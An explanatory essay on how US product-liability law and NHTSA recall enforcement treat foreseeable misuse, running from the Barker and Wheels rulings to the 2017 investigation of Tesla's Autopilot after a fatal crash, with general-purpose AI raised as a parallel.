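# Foreseeable Misuse and Product Defects: From Driver-Assist Recalls to General-Purpose AI

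## What counts as a defect and what counts as misuse

Product liability law holds makers responsible for the harm their defective products cause. Many injuries happen when people use a product carelessly or for the wrong job, so courts and safety regulators have had to decide how much of this misuse a maker should plan for. In the United States, makers must usually allow for *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, meaning use against the product's instructions or purpose that the maker should expect from ordinary human behaviour.

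The engineering society SAE International publishes a scale of driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 2, a driver-assistance system steers and controls speed at the same time, but the driver must watch the road and stay ready to take over. Suppose the driver of a Level 2 car is told this in the manual but starts reading messages on a phone on a long, dull stretch of highway. The car does not react to a stopped truck, and someone dies. Was the car defective, even though every part worked as its engineers intended?

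A similar question now arises with general-purpose AI models. The European Union's AI Act defines these as models that show significant generality, can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are the standard example. A car has one main job, but the same model may draft contracts in one product and tutor children in another, so it is harder to say what counts as misusing it. The law that people now apply to both cars and AI models developed around simpler products, such as soda bottles, lathes and bread vans.

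### Three kinds of defect and two tests of design

American tort law (the law of civil wrongs, mostly made by state courts) sorts product defects into three kinds. The best-known statement of them is the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, published in 1998. It binds no court unless that court adopts it. Steenson (1998), in *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)*, gives the wording from the final draft:

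- A product has a *manufacturing defect* when it departs from its intended design, and the maker is liable however careful it was.
- It has a *design defect* when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm, and leaving that alternative out makes the product not reasonably safe.
- It has a *warning defect* when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced those risks, and leaving them out makes the product not reasonably safe.

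*Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) illustrates a manufacturing defect with a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline fracture in the glass. A loader that tips over because its designers made the base too narrow would have a design defect. A drug sold without mentioning a serious side effect that its maker knew about would have a warning defect. The car on the highway matches its blueprint, and its maker told the driver to watch the road. A lawyer could still argue that the warning was too weak or too easy to miss, but the main argument has to be that the design is defective.

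Courts use two tests to decide whether a design is defective. Under the *consumer expectations test*, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. A bicycle fails this test if its brakes, built exactly to plan, do not stop it in the rain, and a jury would hardly need an engineer's testimony to decide that. Under the *risk-utility test*, the jury weighs the design's dangers against its benefits, usually by comparing it with a safer feasible design. The jury considers how much harm the safer design would have prevented, how much more it would have cost, and how much less useful the product would have been.

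The Supreme Court of California's *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978) combined both tests into one rule, in a case where the maker blamed the user. Ray Barker was filling in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader on a building site. He had received little instruction and had operated the loader only a few times. The ground sloped sharply in several directions. As Barker raised a load of lumber, co-workers saw it start to tip and shouted to him to jump, and a falling piece of lumber hit him as he scrambled away. Barker's expert said that outriggers, arms that extend to steady a machine against the ground, would probably have averted the accident. The maker's experts replied that the loader was stable on the terrain it was meant for, that outriggers would have turned it into a crane, and that Barker had misused it on a slope.

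The jury found for the maker, 10 to 2. The high court reversed because the trial judge had told the jurors that a defective design is one that is unreasonably dangerous for the product's *intended* use. It held that a design is defective in California if the product is less safe than ordinary consumers would expect when used as intended or in another way the maker could reasonably foresee. A design is also defective if its benefits do not outweigh its risks. Once the plaintiff has shown that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

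Other states have been less generous to plaintiffs. About half have dropped or restricted the consumer expectations test in favour of risk-utility, according to *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024). The Restatement's drafters went further and required the plaintiff to point to a reasonable alternative design. Sharkey reports that few courts have adopted that requirement as a formal rule, though most now use some form of risk-utility. The difference may be smaller in practice. Steenson notes that Minnesota's supreme court refused to require an alternative design in every case, but observed that plaintiffs who win almost always offer one. The alternative need not already be on the market. A model jury charge from the New Jersey Courts includes the caution that a design is not automatically defective because another would have been better on balance.

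For the car, the consumer expectations test could favor either side. A buyer who has read the manual expects to have to watch the road, but one who has ridden for an hour without needing to touch anything may have come to expect something else. The risk-utility test gives the two sides more to argue about, because safer designs are easy to name. The maker could have added better driver monitoring, such as a camera that checks where the driver is looking, or usage controls, such as software that lets the system run only on mapped highways. The jury would then have to hear how much each would have cost, how many crashes it would have prevented, and how much it would have annoyed or hindered attentive drivers.

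### Where misuse comes in

The carmaker's obvious reply is that the driver misused the car. But according to the summary of the Restatement's comments in *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?*, from In Compliance Magazine, a maker can be liable for "foreseeable product misuse, alteration, and modification". Under the same comments, the user's conduct affects whether the product was defective, whether the defect caused the injury, and how much of the loss the user should bear.

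Fischer (1979) wrote in a Missouri bar journal that misuse normally matters because it negates the existence of a defect. For example, a chisel is not defective because it snaps when someone uses it to jack up a truck. That reasoning does not apply when the maker should have foreseen the misuse, because the design has to account for foreseeable misuse. The Judicial Council of California's current standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), covers a product "used or misused in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way".

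Unforeseeable use is a much narrower category than unreasonable use, and Adler and Popper (2019), in *The Misuse of Product Misuse*, insist on keeping the two apart. Someone who trims tall weeds with a power lawn mower is being careless, but any mower company could predict it, so the user may still recover damages. Juries decide what ordinary people will predictably do, and their answers are not always consistent. In rulings that In Compliance Magazine lists from David Owen's treatise, courts found it foreseeable that teenagers would pour cologne on a lit candle to scent it, and that workers would disable a machine's safety devices. They found it unforeseeable that someone would throw a beer bottle at a utility pole, and they reached different conclusions about people rocking a vending machine until it fell over.

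A misuse that nobody had thought of when a product went on sale becomes more foreseeable with each report of it, and the maker may then have a separate duty to warn owners or fix the product. Advertising that shows people using the product unsafely can also make misuse more foreseeable. Both points matter for a carmaker that receives crash reports and runs commercials.

Warnings make this harder because everyone knows that people ignore them. The Restatement's comments favour designing a hazard out or guarding against it, with a warning as the last resort, so a maker cannot simply print "watch the road" when a cheap fix is available. Yet if the design is already as safe as it reasonably can be, the maker may rely on an adequate warning, according to the magazine, since otherwise nobody could sell anything with a significant remaining risk. Drivers will quite foreseeably look away, so the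 two sides really differ over the alternative design, and whether a reasonable change to the car would have kept drivers watching the road or kept them safe when they did not.

The Supreme Court of California's *Cronin v. J.B.E. Olson Corp* (1972) shows that a maker can be responsible for injuries in a foreseeable accident even if its product did not cause the accident. William Cronin was driving a bread van in 1966 when a pickup turned across his path and forced the van into a ditch. An aluminium hasp that held the bread trays in place behind the driver's seat broke on impact. The loaded trays slid forward, hit Cronin in the back and threw him through the windshield. His expert testified that the metal was full of holes and cracks. The jury awarded $45,000 against Olson, which had supplied the assembled van.

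Olson argued that it had built the van for "normal" driving, which did not include crashes. The court agreed that a maker should not be strictly liable for injuries from a use it could not reasonably foresee, but said that vehicle makers "must take accidents into consideration as reasonably foreseeable occurrences". A federal appeals court had reached the opposite conclusion in 1966, in *Evans v. General Motors*. Olson also pointed out that the hasp had not caused the collision. The court replied that Cronin had never claimed it did. It was enough that the defective hasp was a substantial factor in his injuries, and according to the expert's evidence, a sound one would have held.

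*Cronin* only partly matches the driver-assist case, because the flaw was in the metal and Cronin himself had ignored no instruction. But the court's refusal to let the maker define the relevant use as the one it had in mind does carry over.

Misuse can also defeat a claim altogether on causation. *The Burden of Proving Misuse in Products Liability Cases* (1991) describes misuse in Colorado law as a matter of cause rather than fault, with the maker contending that the improper use, and not any defect, produced the injury. In California, the plaintiff first presents evidence of an intended or reasonably foreseeable use, and the burden then shifts to the maker to prove that misuse caused the injury, according to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1201. Strict Liability* (2003). Adler and Popper quote a California appeal ruling that lets misuse defeat a claim only when the conduct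 is "so highly extraordinary as to be unforeseeable". Reading a phone at the wheel is reckless, but it is hardly extraordinary in that sense.

Even if the jury finds that a defect in the car helped cause the death, the driver's carelessness can reduce the award. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a practice guide, describes the main rules. Under pure comparative negligence, a plaintiff who is 70% responsible loses 70% of the damages. Under the modified version, a plaintiff more than 50% at fault gets nothing. A few states still bar recovery by anyone who was at fault at all. In one federal case that Adler and Popper cite, a court cut the damages because the user of sauna equipment had been 35% negligent.

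The effect of the driver's fault depends on who died. If it was the driver, the family's award shrinks with the driver's share of the blame. If it was someone in another vehicle who had done nothing wrong, the award isn't reduced for the victim's fault, and the argument is about how the driver and the carmaker should divide the damages.

### A lawsuit and a recall

All of this concerns compensation for people a product has already harmed. A safety regulator instead considers every unit on the road and decides whether the maker must fix them before more people get hurt. The remedy is a recall, in which the maker notifies owners and repairs the product for free.

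Adler and Popper argue that misuse should count for much less in this second setting. A user who loses a lawsuit because of their own conduct may still have revealed that the product is dangerous, and the next user may be a child. Their examples come from the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the agency for household goods. Most of the poisonings that child-resistant packaging guards against happen because an adult left the container within reach, and the mower rules protect people who put their hands under the housing to clear debris. They think it is far easier to redesign a product than to change how people use it, provided the redesign does not unduly raise the price or spoil the product. They accept a limit for highly reckless, unforeseeable behaviour. Adler was a member of the commission when he wrote this, so it is partly a defence of his own agency's powers. They also quote a counterargument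 with some merit from Mississippi's supreme court, which reasoned that if users could recover however badly they behaved, they would have little reason beyond self-preservation to take care. That worry is weaker for recalls, because they do not compensate the careless user.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the US Department of Transportation, regulates car safety under its own statute, which ties a safety-related defect to unreasonable risk. A 1975 federal court ruling governs how far an owner's abuse of a vehicle excuses the maker.

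NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) describes how the agency investigates possible defects. Staff screen complaints, crash reports and manufacturers' data. The generic chart they use to set priorities ranks a suspected problem by how often it occurs, how badly it could injure someone, and whether a typical driver would notice it coming. Fault for the crash is not one of the chart's criteria. If the evidence looks strong enough, staff open a *preliminary evaluation* and send the maker a formal request for documents and data. If they need more, they upgrade it to an *engineering analysis*, which can include vehicle tests, surveys and requests to rival manufacturers. A *recall query* checks whether the maker gave owners proper notice and an adequate remedy in an earlier recall. The agency aims to finish a preliminary evaluation or a recall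 query within eight months and an engineering analysis within 18, according to NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*.

The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* requires the government to publish an initial decision that a defect exists and hear the maker's arguments before making a final decision. If it confirms the defect, it must order the maker to notify owners and remedy the defect. A maker that discovers a safety defect must report and fix it without waiting for an order.

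Cases usually end well before NHTSA makes a formal finding. The maker files a recall report during or after the investigation, and NHTSA records an "influenced recall". In 2019 the agency received 75,267 consumer complaints and oversaw 966 recalls covering 38.6 million vehicles, but needed only 88 formal investigations. This process is quick and gets cars repaired, but it also means the agency seldom has to explain, in a decision a court could review, why the maker was responsible for addressing a given driver behaviour. Anyone looking for the standard has to piece it together from investigation summaries and recall reports.

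The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent agency. According to its *Who We Are and What We Do*, it investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and significant events on the highways and in other modes of transport, determines their probable causes, and issues safety recommendations. It cannot order a recall. Slides by Christopher Hart, a former chairman, describe it as "Not a regulator, can only recommend". The board also does not determine blame or liability, so it can name the driver's inattention and the car's design as causes of the same crash without dividing fault between them. It can urge the carmaker or NHTSA to change something, but either may decline.

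## The 1975 truck-wheel ruling on foreseeable abuse

In the autumn of 1959, General Motors (GM) began offering an optional three-piece disc wheel, supplied by Kelsey-Hayes, on its three-quarter-ton Chevrolet and GMC pickup trucks. Owners could change its tyres in the field, and its small diameter let a camper body sit closer to the ground. By the end of the 1965 model year, when GM dropped the option, about 200,000 trucks had the wheels. Some of the wheels broke, and GM and the government spent years arguing about whether the owners were to blame.

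The argument reached the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, in 1975. Judge Leventhal (1975), in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation*, wrote the court's opinion. Lawyers call the case *Wheels*. No appeals court had previously interpreted the part of the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 that makes manufacturers notify owners of safety defects. (Congress added the duty to repair those defects for free in 1974.)

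### The broken wheels

In September 1968 the consumer advocate Ralph Nader wrote to the National Highway Safety Bureau, which later became NHTSA, about an accident in which a wheel failed and someone was hurt. The bureau opened an investigation. GM had records of 53 failures and attributed them to overloading. The bureau's engineers suspected a manufacturing flaw and calculated that 96% of the known failures happened under loads below the wheel's design strength.

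GM wrote to owners in May 1969 about the dangers of overloading their trucks and overinflating the tyres. That October it offered to replace the wheels for free, but only on the estimated 50,000 trucks that carried campers or other special bodies. The offer excluded about 150,000 plain pickups. Nader sued to make the government investigate again, and the bureau found 98 failures on plain trucks. In November 1970 it directed GM to tell the remaining owners that their wheels were defective. GM refused, and the government took it to court.

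The government submitted sworn statements from 160 owners, who reported 436 wheel failures. Its statistician projected that it could have obtained 707 statements covering 1,503 failures if it had contacted every owner it knew had reported a failure. GM did not deny that a significant number of wheels had failed, but argued that the owners had broken them by loading the trucks beyond the limits in the manual. The trial judge considered the cause irrelevant, ruled for the government without a trial, and later fined GM $100,000.

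### Two definitions the court rejected

The Safety Act did not settle the question, because it defined "defect" circularly, as including "any defect in performance, construction, components, or materials". The current wording is almost the same. The House added "defect in performance" late in the bill's progress, and neither the House report nor the conference report explained the phrase.

GM argued that a part is defective only if a significant number fail while owners follow the maker's specifications. In the trial court, it had also argued that Congress must have meant to use tort law's definition of a defect, which in GM's view required a plaintiff to show that misuse had not caused the failure.

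Leventhal rejected this definition as too narrow. The Act was a preventive measure that supplemented tort law, so rules about who deserves damages did not control it. Adler and Popper later made much the same argument about household goods. Congress was also thinking about ordinary motorists rather than professional test drivers. In the Senate hearings, one senator spoke of giving some extra safety to the "lackadaisical" owner who neglects maintenance and doesn't keep the tyres at the right pressure.

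GM's own statements made it hard for the company to argue that people used its trucks as the manual described. One of its lawyers told the government in 1969 that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion". A company letter from the same year predicted that owners would keep exceeding the weight limits. At the appeal hearing, GM's counsel conceded that a maker might have to anticipate some misuse and build in an extra margin for it.

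The government's lawyers argued, at the other extreme, that a large number of failures proved a defect whatever the cause, and that GM's only possible defence was that the failures had not happened. The trial judge accepted this theory, worried that the government would otherwise have to prove, for every broken wheel, that the owner had not abused it.

Leventhal thought this went too far as well. The Act protects the public against *unreasonable* risk, and the chairman of the Senate committee had explained that the word was meant to bring in some common sense. Leventhal took this to mean balancing safety benefits against economic cost. Makers must build in some margin of safety, but they need not build vehicles that never fail. Tyres that never wear out or brakes that never need relining would cost far too much, if they could be made at all.

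He applied the same reasoning to abuse. A wheel that collapsed under, say, four times its specified load would not be defective for that reason if the load was also twice what anyone could realistically expect. The expected load matters more than the specified one, so a load well above the rating does not excuse the maker if owners commonly carry it.

### The definition it adopted

The court held that a vehicle or part has a defect if it is "subject to a significant number of failures in normal operation". Normal operation includes *specified use*, which follows the maker's instructions and limits, and *ordinary abuse*, the court's term for reasonably foreseeable abuse by owners, including poor maintenance. Failures from *gross abuse*, which is unforeseeable, or from normal ageing and wear do not count toward a defect.

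Leventhal used "foreseeable" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. He meant the expected range of actual use, judged by experience with comparable vehicles and by what the maker had told owners about their trucks. Loading one of these trucks to 12,000 pounds would not count as foreseeable. He accepted that a handful of the more than 300,000 trucks in the model range would perhaps be loaded that heavily, but a maker does not have to design for everything that a few people will probably do.

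The expected range can also differ between groups of users. Police officers drive cars much harder than families do, so a part that fails in police cars may not be defective in the same model when a family owns it. A maker can try to narrow a recall by showing that the failures come from one kind of use. GM in effect tried this with the campers, but the bureau also found failures on trucks without campers.

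### Who has to prove what

The court answered the trial judge's worry about proof by changing who has to prove abuse. In an enforcement case the parts of the argument come in this order:

1. The government shows that there have been a significant number of failures. It does not have to find the engineering cause. "Significant" means only that the number is more than trivial, and it need not be a large share of the parts sold. The court looks at the failure rate, the rate for comparable parts, and how important the part is to driving safely.
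2. The government rules out age and wear. If the part should last as long as the vehicle, as a wheel should, the failures are enough by themselves. For a part that owners expect to replace, the government must show that a significant number failed before replacement was due.
3. The court then presumes that the failures happened in specified use or through ordinary abuse. The government does not have to produce evidence of how each owner treated the vehicle.
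4. The maker can defeat the presumption by proving that gross and unforeseeable abuse, or unforeseeable neglect of maintenance, caused the failures. This is an *affirmative defence*, which means that the maker has to produce the evidence and also persuade the court.

GM could not win at the fourth step just by showing that some owners had grossly overloaded their trucks. If a significant number of failures remained after the court excluded those owners, the wheel would still be defective. The government also had to show that the defect created an unreasonable risk to safety, but nobody disputed that a breaking wheel did.

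The presumption makes a large practical difference because often nobody knows how the owner of a broken part used it. That lack of evidence would have defeated the government's case under GM's definition, but it counts against the maker under the court's. The rule is also somewhat harder on makers than California's tort rule, which requires the injured plaintiff to first offer evidence that the use was foreseeable.

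Leventhal admitted that makers could use the abuse defence to drag out a case while the vehicles stayed on the road. He thought a 1974 amendment reduced this danger because it let the government order a provisional notice to owners before the case ended. But the maker did not have to pay for repairs until it had lost, and many owners would not pay for them themselves. According to a Senate report he cited, the response rate to recalls was 75% when the manufacturer paid, compared with 7.6% in one case where GM had refused to.

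### The 7,500-pound plate

To judge how much overloading was ordinary, a court would first need to know what limit the owners thought they had. The true limit for a truck with these wheels, including its load, was between 5,500 and 6,700 pounds, depending on the tyres. But every truck had a permanent metal plate giving a maximum of 7,500 pounds.

The plate referred owners to a load chart in the manual, but the chart had no entry for the Kelsey-Hayes wheels. The manual's tyre inflation table did list how much weight each tyre could bear, and an owner might reasonably multiply that figure by four. For one type of tyre this gave 7,200 pounds (4 × 1,800), which was 20% over the true limit of 6,000 because the load does not fall equally on the front and rear wheels. One buyer asked about the tyres before he bought his truck. The dealer put him through to a GM representative, who said the four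 tyres together could take 7,600 pounds.

More than 40 of the 160 owners said they had believed the limit was 7,500 pounds. About 50 had told the dealer they wanted the truck for a camper, and many dealers had assured buyers it was suitable. A 1965 Chevrolet brochure showed one of the pickups carrying a camper and towing a sizeable motorboat, which makes it hard to believe GM's claim that the camper boom of the mid-1960s had taken it by surprise.

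A GM vice-president said the company had designed the wheel to take a 15% overload, and experts for the consumer groups thought that was too little. There was also evidence that a brief overload could crack a wheel, which might then break much later under a normal load. If so, a maker might need a larger margin for short peaks than for everyday loads, because many wheels would go through at least one brief overload.

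### Why the letters were not enough

GM also argued that it had already warned people about the dangers of overloading in its letters of May and October 1969. It therefore thought the government should have to prove a defect in trucks that were not overloaded.

The court disagreed. The government had reserved its right to keep investigating when it accepted GM's replacement offer, and the letters did not clearly describe the defect, as the Act required. In them, GM called certain uses of the truck dangerous but never admitted a defect. The May letter recommended action if an owner had carried excessive loads for a substantial period, which implied that overloading for short periods was safe. The October letter offered new wheels only for trucks with campers and other special bodies, so it may have reassured owners of other trucks.

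Telling owners to stop overloading their trucks blames their behaviour, whereas a defect notice would have told them that the wheel lacked an adequate margin of safety. If ordinary abuse can reveal a defect in a product, warning against that abuse does not remove the defect.

GM still won a trial on appeal. Most of the 160 statements said little about how the owners had loaded their trucks, because the government had thought it irrelevant and hadn't asked. Some described very heavy loads, including one that brought a truck's total weight to 9,700 pounds, while others reported failures at or slightly above the true limit. The D.C. Circuit reversed the judgment and sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether gross abuse had caused the failures. Leventhal added that the government might well win, since even substantial overloading could count as ordinary when the plate gave 7,500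 pounds. That November, in *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1975), the D.C. Circuit also vacated the $100,000 fine. *Wheels* established how to judge claims of owner abuse, but the appeals court never decided that these wheels were defective.

### How much risk is unreasonable

Two 1977 cases addressed the question of when a defect creates an unreasonable risk, which nobody had contested in *Wheels*. In both, GM conceded the defect but argued that it would hurt hardly anyone.

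*Pitman Arms* concerned a steering part on 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs. When the part broke, the driver could not steer. GM had sold 26,424 replacements for those two model years, about six times as many as for the two years before or the two years after. By the time of the trial, the cars were about 15 years old and most had been scrapped. GM's expert calculated that, over the remaining life of the cars still in use, about two people would be injured and there was less than a 1% chance of a death. He relied on GM's files, in which 64 confirmed failures had led to two minor accidents. GM also argued that the part broke only during parking and slow turns, when a loss of steering was not dangerous. The government called Karen Arbuckle, an Iowa driver whose steering had failed as she turned right. Her Cadillac had crossed the oncoming lane, which happened to be empty, and hit the opposite kerb.

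The trial judge accepted GM's forecast. The D.C. Circuit reversed in a short unsigned opinion, *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977). The replacement sales, the failures on the road and the loss of control were undisputed, and the majority held that these facts alone showed an unreasonable risk of accidents.

Leventhal dissented in part. He agreed that the judgment for GM could not stand, because 64 complaints were a tiny and possibly unrepresentative sample of the thousands of failures that the sales figures implied. But he thought the majority had treated a strong suspicion of danger as a conclusive presumption. He would have let a manufacturer prove, with good data, that a part fails only where failure is harmless.

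*Carburetors* came later the same year. A metal plug in the carburettors of some 1965 Chevrolets and 1966 Chevrolets and Buicks could come loose and spill petrol into the engine. GM acknowledged at least 665 reports of fires, but it predicted at most three more injuries and called the number of future plug failures negligible. Judge J. Skelly Wright (1977), in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation*, answered that for a defect as dangerous as a sudden engine fire, even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries was unreasonably large. The purpose of the Act was to prevent injuries. Wright also pointed out that if a maker could escape by showing that most of the fires had already happened, it would have every reason to stall. The government had held off ordering a notice about seven years earlier because GM had forecast a steep fall in failures, and that forecast had been wrong.

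GM had cited the passage from *Wheels* on balancing costs. Wright replied that the part at issue had failed to meet GM's own assembly standards from the start, so nobody was asking GM to build a perfect car at any expense.

That reply limits how widely the two cases apply. Both involved hardware that everyone agreed was faulty, and neither decision depended on driver error. A court could demand action over one or two expected injuries without asking whether a safer design was feasible. That low threshold would be harder to apply to a system that works as its engineers intended and becomes dangerous only when the driver stops paying attention, because the cost of a better design would then be part of the dispute.

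### From wheels to software

NHTSA (2016) applied these rulings to automated driving in Enforcement Guidance Bulletin 2016-02, published that September after public comment. The agency wrote that it treats software, including later updates, as motor vehicle equipment. It can therefore seek a recall over a software defect as it can over a carburettor, even if no safety standard yet covers the technology.

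Some commenters had said automated systems should not create unreasonable risks through "predictable abuse". NHTSA agreed, cited *Wheels*, and wrote that such risks may be safety-related defects. It added that manufacturers should account for foreseeable misuse, especially where a driver must interact with the system on the road. A design that does not guard against "reasonably foreseeable driver distraction or error" may present an unreasonable risk.

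The bulletin's first example is a car with an unusual electronic gearshift, without the notches or other physical cues that drivers use to recognise which gear the car is in. A driver may get out believing the car is in park. The maker could prevent this with an effective warning or by immobilising the car when the driver's door opens, and a design that does neither may be unreasonably dangerous. The second example is a partly automated system that lets the driver give up control but may need the driver to take it back at any moment. If the design does not adequately account for a distracted or inattentive driver, it too may present an unreasonable risk. NHTSA later used this reasoning to judge Tesla's driver-assist system, Autopilot.

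Both examples go further than *Wheels*, where the owner's abuse made a part break and investigators could count the broken parts. The gearshift and the driving system may work exactly as intended while the driver makes the mistake. NHTSA could point out that a defect under the Act includes a defect in design, as the court recognised in *Wheels*, but failures are much harder to count when nothing has visibly broken. The government faced this difficulty in *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988). Its evidence of failure was circumstantial, and the D.C. Circuit contrasted it with the earlier records, which had "abounded with broken wheels and failed pitman arms".

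NHTSA avoids this problem by relying on the cause when it knows the cause. *Wheels* lets the agency prove a defect from the record of failures alone when nobody can explain them. For software, NHTSA wrote in the bulletin that a defect also exists once engineers know the root cause of a hazard, even if nothing has failed on the road. That works well for a coding error, but the root cause is less clear when a driver's mind wanders on a long highway. NHTSA doesn't explain in the bulletin how it would distinguish a design that encourages inattention from one that merely allows it.

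NHTSA drew on the two 1977 cases in discussing risk. It said that finding a defect generally involves examining past failures, while judging safety involves predicting future harm. A defect normally has to be likely to cause a "non-negligible" number of crashes, injuries or deaths, but a very small number is enough if the hazard is serious. The agency also quoted *Pitman Arms* for the idea that a systematic defect, prevalent in a class of vehicles, is on its face an unreasonable risk. The bulletin does not mention that those words come from Leventhal's partial dissent, and it leaves out his condition that the defect must lead to failures in a vital component. These omissions probably make little difference for steering or brakes, since the majority was tougher on GM than he was, but they could matter for a feature whose importance to safety is disputed.

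NHTSA stated in the bulletin that the document "does not have the force or effect of law" and that the agency may revise it without notice. NHTSA appears not to have withdrawn the bulletin as of 2026. The agency's public list, *Guidance Documents*, still included it in November 2025, and the Department of Transportation had it on its website in June 2026.

The U.S. Department of Transportation tightened its rules on guidance documents, effective 27 May 2026. *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026) requires the department's agencies to check that new guidance imposes no legal duties beyond those in statutes and regulations. It also gives companies express rights to enforce its procedural protections in administrative proceedings. A carmaker might use those rights against a recall demand that treated the bulletin as law. NHTSA would do better to base such a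 demand on the Safety Act and *Wheels*, which would remain in force even if the agency withdrew the bulletin.

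## The first fatal Autopilot crash and the 2017 finding of no defect

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown was driving a Tesla Model S east along US Highway 27A near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is Tesla's name for a Level 2 system with two main features. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control sets the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle in front, and Autosteer keeps the car in its lane. A truck coming the other way turned left across Brown's side of the highway. His car hit the trailer at 74 mph, passed underneath it and lost its roof. It then ran on for about 910 feet, breaking a utility pole. Brown, who was 40, died. The truck driver was unhurt, and the Florida Highway Patrol cited him for failing to yield.

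The day was clear and the road dry and straight. Brown should have been able to see the truck for at least seven seconds, according to NHTSA's *Investigation* (2017), or for up to 10.4 seconds, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). He did nothing in that time. His last input, almost two minutes earlier, was to raise the cruise speed to 74 mph, nine over the limit. The car gave no collision warning, and its automatic emergency brakes did not engage. Investigators never found out why Brown wasn't watching the road. They found no alcohol or drugs in his blood and no sign that he had been using a phone or laptop, although the crash had damaged two of his devices too badly for them to be sure.

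### How NHTSA reasoned

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE16-007, on 28 June 2016. It covered 43,781 cars, and the agency closed it on 19 January 2017.

The emergency brakes were the easier part of the investigation. NHTSA tested a Model S and a Mercedes C300 on a track, and both avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a dummy vehicle crossing its path. The agency also asked a dozen carmakers about their systems, and none had designed its emergency brakes to stop for crossing traffic in any model year through 2016. Tesla's brakes were therefore about as good as other carmakers', and they had worked as Tesla intended. *Wheels* allows this sort of comparison because the court looked at failure rates for comparable parts.

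But the brakes would not have mattered if Brown had been watching the road, so NHTSA also had to consider the driver. It reviewed crashes in which an airbag deployed while Autopilot was on or within 15 seconds of its being on. Many seemed to involve driver behaviour, such as going too fast for the conditions, distraction, or *mode confusion*, where drivers thought Autopilot was steering when it was not. Most of the crashes developed in less than three or four seconds. NHTSA compared this with a General Motors study, which found that when a car was controlling its speed, or both speed and steering, most of the driver's glances away from the road lasted three seconds or less. The agency called distractions of more than seven seconds, like Brown's, "uncommon, but foreseeable".

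NHTSA cited *Wheels* in a footnote for the rule that a risk from reasonably foreseeable abuse may be a safety-related defect. In another footnote it wrote that drivers don't always read the manual, and that makers therefore have "a responsibility to design with the inattentive driver in mind". Tesla could not win simply by pointing out that Brown had ignored its instructions. The agency could have relied instead on Leventhal's statement in *Wheels* that a maker need not design for everything a few people will probably do, and put a seven-second lapse, which it called "uncommon", in the same class as a pickup loaded to 12,000 pounds.

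NHTSA then sent Tesla a Special Order, a formal demand for information, asking which kinds of misuse the company had considered and what it had done about them. Tesla's engineers had apparently considered every kind NHTSA had seen in the crashes, including use on unsuitable roads. They had also considered that a driver might stop paying attention, fall asleep or become incapacitated. According to NHTSA, Tesla had evaluated these possibilities during design, tested solutions and built the solutions into the version it released. The agency concluded that Tesla's evaluation and actions appeared to have "addressed the unreasonable risk to safety" from misuse.

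That conclusion is mostly about how Tesla designed the product. NHTSA found that the engineers had considered inattentive drivers and added safeguards for them, but it said much less about whether those safeguards worked on ordinary drivers. GM's engineers had also considered overloading when they gave the truck wheel a 15% margin, but the D.C. Circuit did not treat that as an answer in *Wheels*. It focused on how people actually loaded their trucks and how many wheels broke when they did.

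Autopilot monitored drivers' attention mainly by sensing small turning forces on the steering wheel. In Brown's version of the software, the first alert at speeds above 45 mph came after one to five minutes without a detectable hand. In September 2016, Tesla shortened the delay, but it was still two minutes with no vehicle ahead and three with one. The same update added a "strike out" rule, praised by NHTSA, that turned Autopilot off for the rest of the trip if a driver did not respond properly to the alerts. An alert that takes two minutes to appear cannot interrupt a seven-second lapse. It might discourage the habits that lead to such lapses, but NHTSA gave no evidence on whether it did.

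NHTSA also said little about where people used Autopilot. It listed four things that designers of Level 2 systems should consider, and one was restricting the system on roads it was not meant for. It noted that Tesla's manual limited Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads, but that the software let drivers turn it on anywhere. It did not explain why leaving the choice to drivers was an adequate response to a misuse that Tesla had foreseen. The name "Autopilot", which had worried regulators elsewhere, was outside the scope of the investigation.

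NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation of Autopilot without moving to an engineering analysis. It wrote that it had not identified a defect or a "defect trend" at that time and saw no need to examine the issue further. People often describe this outcome as a finding that Autopilot had no defect, but NHTSA wrote that closing the case "does not constitute a finding by NHTSA that no safety-related defect exists", and it reserved the right to act later. In a footnote, it called driver misuse of partly automated cars an emerging issue that it would keep watching.

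### The 40% claim

NHTSA wrote in the report that the crash rate of Tesla's cars had dropped by almost 40% after Autosteer was installed, and that sentence got more attention than the reasoning on misuse.

Tesla supplied mileage and airbag deployment data for its 2014 to 2016 Model S and 2016 Model X cars with the Autopilot hardware package. NHTSA calculated deployments per mile driven before and after each car got Autosteer. It acknowledged in a footnote that the figures covered all driving, whether or not Autopilot was on. Even a correct result would therefore have compared cars with and without Autosteer installed, not driving with and without it in use.

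Randy Whitfield, director of the firm Quality Control Systems, requested the data under the Freedom of Information Act in February 2017 and later sued. Safety Research & Strategies' *New Analysis Challenges Bold Tesla Claims* describes the dispute. Tesla argued that releasing the data would help its competitors, and NHTSA argued that it would expose the agency's internal deliberations. In September 2018 a federal judge declined to rule for either side but found both arguments weak, remarking that the agency seemed to have done "a straightforward mathematical calculation". NHTSA released the data that November, 641 days after the request.

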